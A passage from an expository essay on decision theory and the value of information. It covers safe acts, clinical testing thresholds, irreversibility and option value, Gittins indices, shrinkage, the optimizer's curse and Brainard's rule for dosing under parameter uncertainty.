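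Some philosophers and economists consider such refusals a serious disadvantage of the theories that allow them. Others conclude that free evidence is not always worth having. Ye proposes restricting the principle to resolute agents, who are certain to follow whichever available plan looked best before the evidence arrived. The resolute agent can do the experiment and still take lottery 1, and the agent at the clock can look and still decline both bets, so neither loses by gathering evidence. However, the resolute owner of lottery 1 must keep it even after learning something that makes her prefer lottery 2, and the principle does not apply to someone who doubts that she would.

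### More and less informative evidence

Ye also points out that Good's theorem compares having some evidence with having none, whereas people often choose between two sources of evidence. Someone deciding whether to carry an umbrella, for example, seems better off consulting a reliable weather forecast than an unreliable one if both are free. But either forecast gives that person the same four plans: follow it, do the opposite, always carry the umbrella, or never carry it.

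Ye's explanation is that the plans differ in how they match acts to states. Suppose each forecast is equally reliable on wet and dry days. Someone who follows a forecast that is right 70 per cent of the time carries an umbrella on 70 per cent of wet days and 30 per cent of dry ones. With a perfect forecast, she could produce the same pattern by randomly acting against it 30 per cent of the time. She could also carry the umbrella on all wet days and no dry ones, which the weaker forecast does not allow. Ye argues that, in general, one experiment is more informative than another exactly when, in every decision problem, it allows every pattern of acts across states that the other allows. This is close to Blackwell's comparison by garbling, but described in terms of what an agent can do with the evidence.

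### How a safe act changes the value of a test

Suppose drug A does not exist and Jill must prescribe B or C. Without a test she can only guess, which has an expected utility of −450. In this case, even a poor test is worth a great deal.

| Accuracy of the test | Value when drug A is available | Value when it is not |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0 | 440 |
| 95% | 0 | 495 |
| 99% | 9 | 539 |
| 100% | 20 | 550 |

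Drug A already protects Jill from nearly all the loss her ignorance could cause, so a test can add little. Another safe act would give her some of the same protection. Without drug A, perfect information would be worth 550 to her, but only 100 if she could leave the complaint untreated, at a value of 0.

Taking away a safe act can make information less valuable. For example, suppose a doctor is 99 per cent sure that B is the cure and can run the 90 per cent test for free. If drug A is available, she gives B after a favourable result and A after an unfavourable one, and the test is worth 7.74 to her. If drug A is not available, she gives B whatever the result, because even an unfavourable one leaves her about 92 per cent sure of B, so the test is worth nothing.

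An agent's value function gives the expected utility of her best act at each belief. Jill's is 100 when she is certain of the cure, falls to 80 as her certainty drops to 98.2 per cent, and stays at 80 at lower levels of certainty. Evidence replaces her present belief with a spread of possible beliefs that has the same average, so it has value only if the function bends upward somewhere across that spread. In *Making Information More Valuable*, Whitmeyer (2026) proves that a change to a decision problem makes all information at least as valuable, whatever the agent's starting beliefs, if and only if the new value function minus the old one is convex, meaning that it never bends downward.

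His illustration is a doctor treating an injured hand, which may be sprained, broken, or broken with the bone displaced. At first she can only apply a cast or do nothing. Adding surgery, which is best only if she is confident that the bone is displaced, makes all information at least as valuable as before. Adding exercises makes some information less valuable. They are better than doing nothing if the hand is broken but worse if it is sprained, so they become the best choice when she is unsure which it is. A doctor evenly balanced between the cast and doing nothing could have used even weak evidence to decide, but now she would prescribe exercises whatever that evidence showed.

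A single added act passes Whitmeyer's test if it replaces only one of the existing acts as the best choice at some beliefs, as surgery does. The exercises replace each existing act at some beliefs, and drug A does the same to B and C. He also shows that removing acts never makes all information more valuable, except in trivial cases where either the removed acts or the remaining ones were never worth choosing. The jump from 20 to 550 therefore depends on Jill's even odds, and the effect can reverse, as it does for the doctor who is 99 per cent sure of B.

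### An act the expert never needs

Gathering information is itself an act. Suppose that a perfect blood test lowers the score by 5 points. Jill can test and then give the cure, which scores 95 whether the cure is B or C. An expert who already knows the cure would score 100 by giving it at once. Testing first is therefore second-best in both states, like drug A, but it beats drug A's 80. Jill should test first, even though the fully informed expert never would. An expert who is not fully informed may still want the test. For example, a doctor who is 99 per cent sure of B should accept a loss of up to 11 points for perfect information.

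The value of a test has to be weighed against the delay it causes. If the laboratory takes a week and the patient loses 12 points from a week of itching, Jill should still order a perfect test, which is worth 20, but not the 99 per cent test, which is worth 9. Waiting may also keep options open, which has a value of its own. Ye notes that evidence also takes effort to process and that too much of it may cloud a person's judgement.

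### When to test, treat or do neither

Medical tests can also injure or kill. This is one reason why Pauker and Kassirer's method, in *The threshold approach to clinical decision making*, has two thresholds. Habbema (1995), in *Clinical decision theory*, works through an example with a patient who may have a deep venous thrombosis, a blood clot that can cause a fatal embolism. The treatment is a drug that prevents clotting but can cause fatal bleeding. Habbema counts only short-term deaths and estimates the risks from the medical literature of the time:

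| | Treat | Do not treat |
|---|---|---|
| Patient has a clot | 2% die | 10% die |
| Patient has no clot | 1% die | 0% die |

Treatment lowers the risk of death by 8 percentage points for a patient with a clot and raises it by 1 point for a patient without one. If no further test is available, the doctor should treat when the probability of a clot is above 1/9, or 11.1 per cent.

Now suppose she can order venography, an X-ray examination of the veins that Habbema assumes to be perfectly accurate but fatal in 0.2 per cent of cases. Let p be the probability of a clot. If she would otherwise withhold treatment, the test helps only patients with a clot, who each gain 8 points, so testing is better when 8p is more than 0.2, that is, when p is above 2.5 per cent. If she would otherwise treat, the test helps only patients without a clot, who each avoid a risk of 1 point, so testing is better when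 1 − p is more than 0.2, that is, when p is below 80 per cent. She should neither test nor treat below 2.5 per cent, test between 2.5 and 80 per cent, and treat without testing above 80 per cent.

At a 20 per cent probability of a clot, for instance, about 20 patients in 1,000 would die without treatment and 12 would die if the doctor treated them all. If she tested them first with venography, 6 would die, including 2 killed by the test. At 90 per cent, 19 would die if she treated everyone and 20 if she tested first. A doctor who already knew which patients had clots would never order venography, since it would kill 2 patients in 1,000 and give her no new information.

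*Risk aversion and the value of diagnostic tests* (Bleichrodt, Crainich and colleagues, 2020) gives a general formula for the value of a perfect test to a risk-neutral patient. Let b be the benefit of treatment to a sick patient and c its harm to a healthy one. The test is worth pb when the probability of disease p is below the action threshold for treatment, and (1 − p)c when it is above. A perfect test is therefore most valuable at the threshold, where the doctor is indifferent between treating and not treating. With Habbema's figures it is worth 0.89 percentage points there, so if venography killed more than 0.89 per cent of patients, it would not be worth doing at any probability of disease.

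A less accurate test is worth using over a narrower range of disease probabilities. *The therapeutic threshold in clinical decision-making for TB* sets out the calculation for tuberculosis, where doctors often have to rely on imperfect tests. The calculation uses a test's sensitivity, the proportion of sick patients it detects, and its specificity, the proportion of healthy patients it clears. If a test for clots had a sensitivity and a specificity of 90 per cent and the same 0.2 per cent risk of death, then on Habbema's other figures it would be worth using only when the probability of a clot was between about 4 and 41 per cent.

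These calculations treat a test result as positive or negative, but many tests produce a number or a grade. For those tests, the best cut-off depends on how likely the disease was before testing. Mungan, in *The Undertesting Bias in Clinical Decision Making*, argues that threshold models that ignore this dependence lead to too little testing.

Doctors may not follow such models. In *Dual Processing Model for Medical Decision-Making*, Tsalatsanis, Hozo and colleagues (2015) combine expected utility with regret, which they use to represent intuitive judgement, and apply this to the decision whether to biopsy a man who may have prostate cancer. They report that their model explains decisions about testing better than expected utility alone. In the extreme case, where a doctor relies entirely on intuition and ignores probabilities, a test contributes nothing to her decision, because a test works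 by changing the probability of disease.

Bleichrodt and colleagues show that whether a more risk-averse patient values a test more depends on how likely the disease is. When the disease is unlikely, the patient would go untreated without the test. The test leads to treatment if he is sick, which improves his worst outcome, so a more risk-averse patient values it more. When the disease is likely, he would take the treatment without the test. The test then spares him the side effects if he is healthy, which improves only his best outcome, so a more risk-averse patient values it less. These results count only the benefit of better treatment decisions. If relief from uncertainty about the diagnosis also counts, greater risk aversion always makes the test more valuable.

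## Acts that cannot be undone, and when to wait

The doctors in the last section had to accept the costs and risks of a test to get their evidence. In many other decisions, the agent can get evidence just by waiting, and the drawback is the delay. Whether the evidence is worth the delay depends largely on whether she could undo the act if it turned out badly.

### The irreversibility effect

Suppose a town can build a dam for 100 and cannot recover any of the cost. The dam will be worth 150 if future demand for electricity is high and 60 if it is low, and the town thinks the two are equally likely. Building now is therefore worth 0.5 × 150 + 0.5 × 60 − 100 = 5. If the town waits a year, it will know the level of demand and can then choose to build only if demand is high, for a gain of 50. Suppose its discount factor is 0.9, meaning that it values a gain next year at nine tenths of the same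 gain today. Waiting is then worth 0.9 × 0.5 × 50 = 22.5. The town should wait, although building now would pay on average.

An expert who knows that demand will be high builds at once, because building yields 50 and waiting yields 45. An expert who knows that demand will be low abandons the dam. Neither gains anything by waiting, and neither would ever wait if keeping the site free for a year cost even a little. Waiting, like choosing drug A, is useful only to an agent who knows less than the expert.

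By the formula for the action threshold, the chance to wait doubles the probability of high demand that the town needs before building now. If the town had to build now or never, a successful dam would gain 50 over not building and a failed one would lose 40, so the town should build if the probability of high demand is above 1/(1 + 50/40), or 0.44. If the town can wait, building now gains only 5 over waiting when demand is high, but still loses 40 when demand is low. The threshold rises to 1/(1 + 5/40), or 0.89. Waiting can be the better choice even if the news it brings is not conclusive. At even odds, waiting for a forecast beats building now if the forecast is right more than about 57 per cent of the time, whether demand turns out high or low.

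Suppose the town could instead rent generators with the same costs and returns as the dam, but could hand them back for a total loss of 2 if demand proved low. Starting now would be worth 0.5 × 50 − 0.5 × 2 = 24, which is more than the 22.5 from waiting. At even odds, waiting is better only if undoing a failure costs more than 5, which is what a year's delay costs when demand is high.

Two 1974 papers, one by Claude Henry and the other by Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, introduced this reasoning to economics. They showed that an agent who expects to learn more before her later choices should take a less irreversible position today, a result now called the irreversibility effect. Arrow and Fisher studied the development of natural environments and concluded in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974) that an efficient policy will generally restrict such development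 to some extent.

In an all-or-nothing choice like the dam, the town has nothing left to decide once it has built, so later news is of no use to it. If it has waited, it still has a decision to make, and by Good's theorem free news never lowers the value of that decision. The prospect of news can therefore change the best choice from building to waiting, but not the reverse. In Arrow and Fisher's model, the developer can also develop only part of the land. Attanasi and Montesano (2010) explain in *Testing Value vs Waiting Value in Environmental Decisions under Uncertainty* that the best choice is still all or nothing, because the payoffs are proportional to the amount developed.

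### Two measures of what waiting is worth

Economists use two quantities to correct the simple rule "build if the expected return is positive". The first, the quasi-option value, came from work by Arrow, Fisher and Henry, and later by Michael Hanemann. Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck developed the second, usually just called the option value, in a 1994 book that treats investments like financial options. Traeger's *What's the Option?* (2013) explains the difference.

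The quasi-option value is the value that learning adds if the town has already decided not to build this year. Waiting and learning is worth 22.5. Waiting without learning is worth 0.9 × 5 = 4.5, because the town could still build next year on its present evidence. The quasi-option value is the difference, 18.

The Dixit-Pindyck option value is what the town gains from being able to wait and learn, rather than having to choose now or never. The town's best plan is worth 22.5 if it can wait and 5 if it can't, so the option value is 17.5. This is 0.5 lower than the quasi-option value because delaying the dam without learning anything would reduce its value from 5 to 4.5.

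The two measures can differ by much more. The table adds a dam that is worth 550 if demand is high, and a factory from Dixit and Pindyck. *Dixit-Pindyck and Arrow-Fisher-Hanemann-Henry Option Concepts in a Finance Framework* (2015) reworks the factory example. The factory costs 1600 and makes one widget a year. A widget sells for 200 this year and is equally likely to sell for 100 or 300 in every later year. The interest rate is 10 per cent.

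| | Act now | Wait and learn | Wait without learning | Quasi-option value | Option value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dam worth 150 or 60 | 5 | 22.5 | 4.5 | 18 | 17.5 |
| Dam worth 550 or 60 | 205 | 202.5 | 184.5 | 18 | 0 |
| Widget factory | 600 | 773 | 545 | 227 | 173 |

The town should build the second dam at once, because a year's delay would now cost 45 if demand were high. The option value is zero, as it always is when acting now is best. The quasi-option value is still 18, because waiting would let the town avoid an even chance of losing 40 next year. A positive quasi-option value is therefore not a sufficient reason to wait.

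A small quasi-option value is not a sufficient reason to act, either. Traeger describes a project that costs 1 and is worth 4 or nothing at even odds, so acting now is worth 1. With a discount factor of 0.9, the quasi-option value is only 0.45. But an investor who waits can still invest next year without learning anything new, and that option is worth 0.9. The correct comparison is between the value of acting now and the sum of these two values, which is 1.35, so waiting is better. Traeger finds the option value simpler as a decision rule, because waiting is right whenever it is positive, but thinks the quasi-option value shows more clearly what the agent gains by learning. According to the 2015 paper, the quasi-option value has only limited use in applied work.

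Both measures differ from the value of information in the last section. *Information and the concept of option value* (Hanemann, 1989) shows that quasi-option value is distinct from the value of information in the whole decision problem. If the town could learn the level of demand today, its expected payoff would rise from 5 to 25, so the information would be worth 20. Learning it a year from now is worth less because of the delay.

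### When today's choice also changes tomorrow's payoffs

Many irreversible choices are a matter of degree, such as how much to emit or how much to invest. For these, Larry Epstein gave a general condition in 1980, which Narain, Hanemann and Fisher (2002), in *Uncertainty, Learning, and the Irreversibility Effect*, restate. Let x be the amount the agent chooses now and π her probabilities after she has seen the evidence. Let J(x, π) be the highest expected payoff she can then obtain in the second period. Epstein's theorem is that

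- if ∂J/∂x is concave in π, an agent who expects better evidence chooses the same x or less;
- if ∂J/∂x is convex in π, she chooses the same x or more.

The derivative ∂J/∂x measures how much a little more x now changes her later payoff. Better evidence spreads out the beliefs she may come to hold without changing their average. If the derivative is concave in those beliefs, the spread lowers its average value, so a little more x now is worth less to her and she chooses less of it. The dam problem has a version of this property. The value of having built is linear in the probability of high demand and the value of having waited is convex, so the advantage of having built is concave. In other problems the derivative may be neither concave nor convex, and then the theorem does not determine whether better evidence leads her to choose more or less x.

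The irreversibility effect can fail when today's choice directly affects tomorrow's payoffs as well as limiting tomorrow's options. For example, carbon dioxide emitted today adds to the damage that later emissions will do. In 1997 Alistair and David Ulph showed that the effect fails even in what they called a textbook model of global warming. In some circumstances, the prospect of learning more makes higher emissions today the better choice.

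Precautions can be irreversible too. If the town were considering a flood wall instead of a dam, with the same costs and the same two possible returns, then by the same calculation it should leave itself unprotected for a year. Charles Kolstad similarly argued in 1996 that a country that invests in pollution control and then learns that the damage is small cannot get rid of the equipment at once. An argument from irreversibility therefore has to compare how hard it is to undo the risky act with how hard it is to undo the protection against it.

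### Prudence and risk aversion

Gollier, Jullien and Treich (2000), in *Scientific progress and irreversibility*, looked for the conditions under which expected scientific progress justifies earlier prevention. Their interest was in the Precautionary Principle of the Rio Declaration, under which a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible damage. In their model, a society consumes a good that may turn out to be toxic. It chooses c₁ in the first period, receives evidence s about the toxicity x, and then chooses c₂. A fraction δ of the first period's consumption is still harmful in the second period. Society's problem is

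$$\max_{c_1}\; u(c_1) + E\Big[\max_{c_2} E\big[v\big(c_2 - x(\delta c_1 + c_2)\big)\,\big|\,s\big]\Big]$$

where u and v are the utilities of consumption in the two periods, the second after deducting the damage. Prevention means a lower c₁. Better evidence has two opposing effects on it. It lets society adjust c₂ to the danger, so people expect to be better off later and have less reason to sacrifice now. But because c₂ now depends on the evidence, future consumption also becomes more uncertain, which is a reason to hold something back.

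The size of the first effect depends on absolute risk aversion, A, and the size of the second on absolute prudence, P:

$$A = -\frac{v''}{v'}, \qquad P = -\frac{v'''}{v''}$$

Absolute risk aversion (A) measures how fast an extra unit of consumption loses value as consumption rises, which determines how much a person would pay to avoid a small risk. Absolute prudence (P) measures how strongly she increases her saving when the future becomes riskier. Gollier and colleagues prove that if the toxicity has only two possible levels, or if the risk is small, better evidence brings prevention forward if and only if P is at least 2A. Early prevention is strictly better only if P is more than 2A.

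Economists often assume that relative risk aversion is constant, which means that v(c) = c^(1−γ)/(1−γ) for some coefficient γ. Differentiating gives v′ = c^(−γ), v″ = −γc^(−γ−1) and v‴ = γ(γ+1)c^(−γ−2), so

$$A = \frac{\gamma}{c}, \qquad P = \frac{\gamma + 1}{c}$$

P is greater than 2A when γ + 1 > 2γ, or γ < 1. When γ = 1, utility is logarithmic, the two effects cancel, and the prospect of learning does not change c₁. When γ > 1, the prospect of learning makes society consume more now. The more risk-averse society therefore puts prevention off, because it gains more comfort from knowing that it can respond later.

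Estimates of γ vary too widely to show whether the condition holds. Gollier and colleagues cite figures from 0.1 to 100, and note that a value of around 30 would be needed to explain why shares have earned so much more than safe assets. They also show that the condition is not sufficient for every kind of risk. For any utility function outside a family that includes those with constant relative risk aversion, they can construct a case in which better evidence lowers present consumption and another in which it raises it.

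These results hold even if society can fully offset its earlier consumption. Consumption becomes irreversible when c₂ cannot be negative, because society then cannot remove the toxic stock faster than it decays. Gollier and colleagues simulate both versions. Their evidence ranges from worthless to strong enough to move the probability of high toxicity from 50 per cent to either 30 or 70. With a square-root utility function (γ = 0.5), the strongest evidence lowers present consumption from 10 to 4 if society can remove the stock, and to less than 2 if it cannot. With logarithmic utility, evidence changes present consumption only if the stock cannot be removed and the evidence is strong enough that society might later want to remove some of it. With γ = 2, the two effects oppose each other, so better evidence can raise or lower present consumption.

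Narain and colleagues argue that the irreversibility effect is more robust than this literature suggests, because the conditions in the earlier papers are sufficient for the effect but not necessary. This is compatible with much of what Gollier and colleagues prove, since their condition is necessary only to guarantee the effect for every improvement in the evidence.

Their second argument is about what counts as flexible. In one of Epstein's examples, a firm must choose its machinery before it learns the price of its product, but can hire workers afterwards. Expecting to learn the price leads some firms to buy less machinery and others to buy more, which Epstein took as a failure of the effect. Narain and colleagues reply that a firm that can easily replace machines with workers keeps the widest range of possible outputs by buying few machines, while a firm that cannot does so by buying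 many. On this measure, both kinds of firm choose more flexibility when they expect to learn. The reply is convincing for this example, but it means that nobody can follow the advice to "stay flexible" until someone has worked out which choice is the flexible one.

Narain and colleagues accept that the effect fails in another of Epstein's examples, in which a person saves at a known rate of return and later learns what further saving will earn. Saving more now leaves her more to invest if the news is good, but if her γ is above one, the prospect of learning makes her save less. Narain and colleagues use simulations that separate risk aversion from unwillingness to shift consumption between periods, and they attribute the result to the unwillingness. They call the case special and probably unimportant in practice. That is doubtful, because in the standard model a γ above one always comes with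 this unwillingness, and many of the values economists use are above one.

### Do people keep their options open?

Rauchs and Willinger (1996), in *Experimental Evidence on the Irreversibility Effect*, tested Henry's prediction in a laboratory. Student subjects made two choices, the first framed as a portfolio decision and the second as an investment decision. The experimenters varied how much information subjects could expect to receive between the two. Subjects who expected more information took more flexible positions in the first choice, and Rauchs and Willinger conclude that their data strongly support the effect.

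This evidence does not establish why people behave this way. In a companion paper in French, Willinger and Rauchs (1996) find that the effect is also compatible with people not maximising expected utility. People may keep their options open because they generally prefer flexibility, which would serve them well with the dam but badly where Epstein's condition favours less flexibility.

In *Is the Experimental Auction a Dynamic Market?*, Corrigan (2004) found a related pattern in bids for goods. Participants' bids depended on how hard they thought it would be to delay or reverse the purchase outside the experiment, as option theory predicts.

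### When the only way to learn is to act

The town learned about demand whether or not it built the dam. If it could learn what the power was worth only by building the dam, waiting a year would bring no new information and be worth only 4.5, so building now would be better. The town might do better still by starting with a trial. Suppose it can build a tenth of the project for a tenth of the cost and return, and that doing so reveals the value of the rest. The trial is worth 0.5 on average. If it succeeds, the town builds the remainder next year, which is worth 0.9 × 0.5 × 45 = 20.25 today. The total is 20.75, against 5 for building everything now. A smaller trial would be even better, provided it revealed as much.

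If developing a natural resource is the only way to learn what its development would do, leaving all of it untouched is no longer the best policy. Attanasi and Montesano trace this argument to two 1984 papers, one by A. Myrick Freeman and the other by Jon Miller and Frank Lad. Freeman assumed that even the smallest development would reveal everything, but Attanasi and Montesano think the chance of learning usually grows with the amount developed. A deeper well is more likely to show whether a field contains oil, and felling a few trees reveals little about whether a species would survive the loss of its forest.

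In their model, information may also arrive without testing, and the chance to test can then lead to more preservation. A developer who cannot learn by testing chooses between developing everything and developing nothing. If testing is possible, someone who would otherwise have developed everything may develop only part of the land, see what happens, and keep the rest if the results favour preservation. Charlier (1997), in *Effet irréversibilité et information endogène*, considers the release of genetically modified organisms, where the irreversible commitment is the source of information. He finds that the irreversibility effect can then disappear for some sizes of commitment.

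When a bad trial does little lasting harm, an agent's lack of information can be a reason to experiment. Suppose an agent has ten rounds in which to choose between two options. One is known to pay 1 a round. The other pays either 3 or −2 every round, with equal probability, and a single trial reveals which. The unknown option averages only 0.5 a round, so with one round left she should take the known option. With ten rounds left, she should try the unknown option first. If it pays 3, she stays with it and collects 30. If it pays −2, she switches to the known option for the other nine rounds and ends with 7. Trying the unknown option first is therefore worth 0.5 × 30 + 0.5 × 7 = 18.5 on average, compared with 10 for taking the known option every round.

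An expert who knew the unknown option was bad would never take it, but the less-informed agent should try it for one round and then drop it. This is the reverse of Jill's case, because here the expert would have avoided the bold first step. The agent does only slightly worse than an expert, who would average 20.

Now suppose a bad draw loses her 30 and ends the sequence. Trying the unknown option is worth 0.5 × 30 − 0.5 × 30 = 0, so she should take the known option for all ten rounds. The odds and the prize are the same as before, but she can no longer limit the loss by switching back.

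### The Gittins index

With many unknown options, each needing several trials, the number of possible plans grows very quickly. In the 1970s the statistician John Gittins showed that the agent can instead give each option a number, calculated without looking at the others, and always choose the option with the highest number. She recalculates an option's number each time she tries it.

This number, the Gittins index, is the fixed payment per round that would make her indifferent between taking that payment for ever and trying the option with the right to switch to the payment whenever she liked. If r_t is what the option pays in round t and β is the discount factor, the index is

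$$\lambda = \max_{\tau} \frac{E\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\tau-1} \beta^t r_t\right]}{E\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\tau-1} \beta^t\right]}$$

where τ is the round in which she stops, which must come after at least one trial and may depend on what she has seen. The top line is the discounted payoff she expects before stopping, and the bottom line is the discounted number of rounds she expects to spend.

If the option is equally likely to pay 3 or −2 every round, with a discount factor of 0.9 and no last round, the best stopping rule is to continue forever if it pays 3 and stop after one round if it pays −2. An endless series of rounds counts as 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10 rounds after discounting. The expected discounted payoff is therefore 0.5 × 30 − 0.5 × 2 = 14, and the expected discounted number of rounds is 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 1 = 5.5. Dividing the first by the second gives an index of about 2.55. The agent should therefore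 try the unknown option even if a known alternative pays 2.5 a round, which is five times the unknown option's average.

An option that is certain to pay 0.5 a round has the same average but an index of only 0.5. The first option's index is higher only because the agent does not know what it will pay. An option that pays 8 or −7 also averages 0.5, and its index is about 6.6. A wider spread raises the index because she can repeat a good result for as long as she likes but has to bear a bad one only once. This advantage shrinks if she cares less about later rounds. With a discount factor of 0.5, the first option's index falls to 1.33, and if only the present round matters, it equals the average of 0.5.

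Gittins's result requires that trying one option reveals nothing about the others, that the discount factor stays the same, and that an option the agent leaves alone is still there, unchanged, when she returns to it. A trial that ends the sequence violates the last condition, because it also destroys the known option. The agent then has to value the whole plan, as in the example where a bad draw meant a loss of 30.

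She will often not know in advance whether she could recover from a bad trial. In the ten-round example, if q is the probability that a bad draw loses her 30 and ends the sequence, instead of losing her 2 and letting her switch, then trying is worth 18.5 − 18.5q, and she should try if q is below about 46 per cent. If the larger loss were 300 instead of 30, q would have to be below about 5.5 per cent. It may therefore be worth finding out first whether she could recover from a failure, for instance by asking someone who knows.

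## Noisy estimates and smaller steps

In the examples so far, the agent knew what each act would yield in each state and was unsure only about which state was the true one. Often, though, she has only a rough estimate of what an act is worth, such as a consultant's forecast of a project's profit. How much she should rely on the estimate depends on how noisy it is. Two agents with the same estimate can therefore be right to act differently, even if both are risk-neutral.

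### Shrinkage

Suppose the true values of a kind of option are normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. An expert and a less-informed agent each estimate the value of one such option. Their errors are also normally distributed with mean 0, with a standard deviation of 0.5 for the expert and 2 for the agent. Both estimates are +3.

Neither agent should take this estimate at face value. Only about one option in 740 is worth 3 or more, so a lower value combined with a favourable error is a likelier explanation. The standard formula, which *Bayesian Inference* derives, is an average of the prior mean and the estimate, each weighted by its precision (one divided by its variance). With a prior mean of 0 and a prior variance of 1, an estimate x whose error has standard deviation s gives

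$$E[\text{value} \mid x] = \frac{x}{1 + s^2}$$

The option is therefore worth 3/1.25 = 2.4 to the expert and 3/5 = 0.6 to the less-informed agent. If a safe act is worth 1, the expert should take the option and the less-informed agent should take the safe act. Statisticians use the term "shrinkage" for this pull towards the prior average.

The expert needs an estimate above 1.25 for the option to beat the safe act, and the less-informed agent needs one above 5. The expert gets such an estimate for about 13 per cent of options and the less-informed agent for about 1.3 per cent, although 16 per cent of options are worth more than 1. The expert could reproduce the other agent's estimates by adding random noise to her own, so this is another case of Blackwell's garbling.

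Shrinkage can also make the less-informed agent bolder. Suppose the safe act is worth −1 and both agents estimate the option at −3. After shrinkage, the expert values the option at −2.4 and declines it, while the less-informed agent values it at −0.6 and takes it. Shrinkage makes the less-informed agent more cautious only when the safe act is better than the average option.

### The optimizer's curse

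Most agents compare several options and choose the one with the highest estimate. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) showed that such an agent should expect to be disappointed, even if every estimate is right on average. An option can rank first because it is good or because its estimate was too high, so the highest estimate tends to be too high. Bidders who estimate the value of the same prize face a related problem, the winner's curse.

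Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer’s Curse*, gives a short proof. Write μ for an option's true value and V for its estimate. Let i be the option with the highest estimate and j the option that is truly best. Then

$$V_i - \mu_i \;\ge\; V_j - \mu_j$$

because V_i is at least as high as V_j and μ_i is no higher than μ_j. The right-hand side averages zero, since the estimates are unbiased and the errors have no influence on which option is truly best. The left-hand side, which is the agent's disappointment, therefore averages zero or more.

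Smith and Winkler calculate the disappointment for options that are all worth exactly zero, with independent normal errors. It averages 0.56 standard deviations of the error with two options, 0.85 with three, 1.03 with four and 1.54 with ten. *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* quotes a textbook figure of about 2 for thirty. If the standard deviation is 2, the highest of ten estimates will average 3.08 even though every option is worth zero, so an estimate of +3 should not impress the less-informed agent if it is the highest of ten.

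The curse is weaker when the options differ more in true value, because the best one is then more likely to have the highest estimate. In their correction to the original article, Smith and Winkler (2007) report that a simulation error had made the curse appear to weaken much faster than it does as these differences grow. With three options worth −1, 0 and 1 and errors with a standard deviation of 1, the agent picks the best option 73 per cent of the time. Her average disappointment is 0.54, not the 0.22 given in the original article. Positive correlation between the errors also weakens the curse, since an error that raises every estimate equally doesn't change their ranking.

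Now suppose the expert and the less-informed agent each choose the highest of ten estimates, and the true values vary as in the first example.

| | Expert | Less-informed agent |
|---|---|---|
| Average of the highest estimate | 1.72 | 3.44 |
| Average true value of that option | 1.38 | 0.69 |
| Average disappointment | 0.34 | 2.75 |

The less-informed agent has the more exciting estimate and the worse option. On average, she would do better with a safe act worth 1.

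Smith and Winkler's remedy is to shrink the estimates before choosing. The agent specifies a prior distribution for the true values and a distribution for the errors, applies Bayes' rule, and ranks the options by their posterior means. If her prior and error distribution are correct, choosing the top option introduces no further bias, because the posterior means are right on average given the estimates that determine the choice. A reader of *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* objects that shrinking only produces a new set of estimates with the same problem, but the original estimates have that problem because they are right on average only given the true values, which the agent doesn't know.

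If every option has the same prior and the same amount of noise, shrinkage leaves their order unchanged and affects only how they compare with a safe act. With unequal noise, it can change the order. Another reader imagines ten boxes of coins, each labeled with an estimate of the number inside. The first label reads 50 and has no error. The other nine read 53, 52, 37, 60, 44, 36, 56, 45 and 54, and the error in each is the difference between two rolls of a twenty-sided die. The box marked 50 is the best choice because the other nine each contain 45 coins, even though one of them is marked 60.

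Firms face the same problem when they run many randomised trials of product changes and adopt the changes that did best. *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage* (Mudd, Zaidi and colleagues, 2026) proposes a form of shrinkage for these trials.

### A dose of uncertain strength

Some choices are about how much to do. Suppose a central bank wants to lower inflation by an amount T by raising its interest rate by x. Each unit of x lowers inflation by b, but the bank knows only that b has mean m and variance v. If it were sure that b equalled m, it would set x to T/m. Brainard (1967) showed in *Uncertainty and the effectiveness of policy* that uncertainty about b can change the best x.

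The bank wants to minimise the expected square of its miss, which is

$$E\big[(T - bx)^2\big] = (T - mx)^2 + vx^2$$

The first term is the square of the average miss, and the second is the variance that the policy itself creates. Setting the derivative with respect to x to zero gives

$$-2m(T - mx) + 2vx = 0, \qquad x^* = \frac{mT}{m^2 + v} = \frac{T/m}{1 + v/m^2}$$

With a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.5, v/m² is 0.25 and the bank should choose 80 per cent of the certainty dose. A small cut from the full dose hardly changes the first term but noticeably reduces the second. The Banque de France illustrates the rule with a remark by Jerome Powell, then chair of the US Federal Reserve, that a doctor unsure of a medicine's potency should start with a somewhat smaller dose.

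Suppose b is equally likely to be 0.5 or 1.5, and T is 1. The full dose misses by 0.5 either way, so the expected squared miss is 0.25. A dose of 0.8 lowers inflation by 0.4 or 1.2, for squared misses of 0.36 and 0.04, which average 0.20. This is the best dose when the loss is the squared miss. If the loss were proportional to the size of the miss, the best dose would be lower, at two thirds.

An expert who knew b would choose a dose of 2 if b were 0.5 and a dose of 0.67 if b were 1.5. The bank's dose of 0.8 is therefore smaller than the expert's when the policy is weak and larger when it is strong. Under Brainard's rule, the bank does less than it would if it were certain that b had its average value, but not always less than an expert would.

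### When uncertainty calls for a larger dose

Reinhart (2003), in *Making Monetary Policy in an Uncertain World*, notes that a substantial body of work since 1967 has shown that Brainard's advice does not hold everywhere. One exception arises in Brainard's own model. Suppose that outside forces also lower inflation by an uncertain amount u, which averages zero. If u is unrelated to b, it adds the same variance whatever the bank does, so the best dose stays the same. But if u and b have covariance c, the best dose becomes

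$$x^* = \frac{mT - c}{m^2 + v}$$

Suppose m and T are still 1, the standard deviation of b is still 0.5, and the standard deviation of u is 1. If the correlation between b and u is −0.8, then c is −0.4 and the best dose is 1.4/1.25 = 1.12, which is more than the certainty dose. The policy is then strongest when outside forces are pushing inflation up, so a larger dose makes inflation steadier. If the correlation is +0.8, the best dose falls to 0.48.

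Söderström (2002), in *Monetary Policy with Uncertain Parameters*, found another exception. A bank that is unsure how long inflation persists may do best to respond more strongly to shocks, because this reduces its uncertainty about future inflation. In the same model, uncertainty about the other parameters weakens the response.

A simplified version shows why. Suppose inflation is 1 point above target. The bank can remove an amount x at a cost of λx² in lost output, where λ is the weight it gives to output. By next year, the remaining 1 − x will have been multiplied by a persistence factor a, which has mean α and variance σ². The bank minimises

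$$\lambda x^2 + (\alpha^2 + \sigma^2)(1 - x)^2, \qquad \text{so} \qquad x^* = \frac{\alpha^2 + \sigma^2}{\lambda + \alpha^2 + \sigma^2}$$

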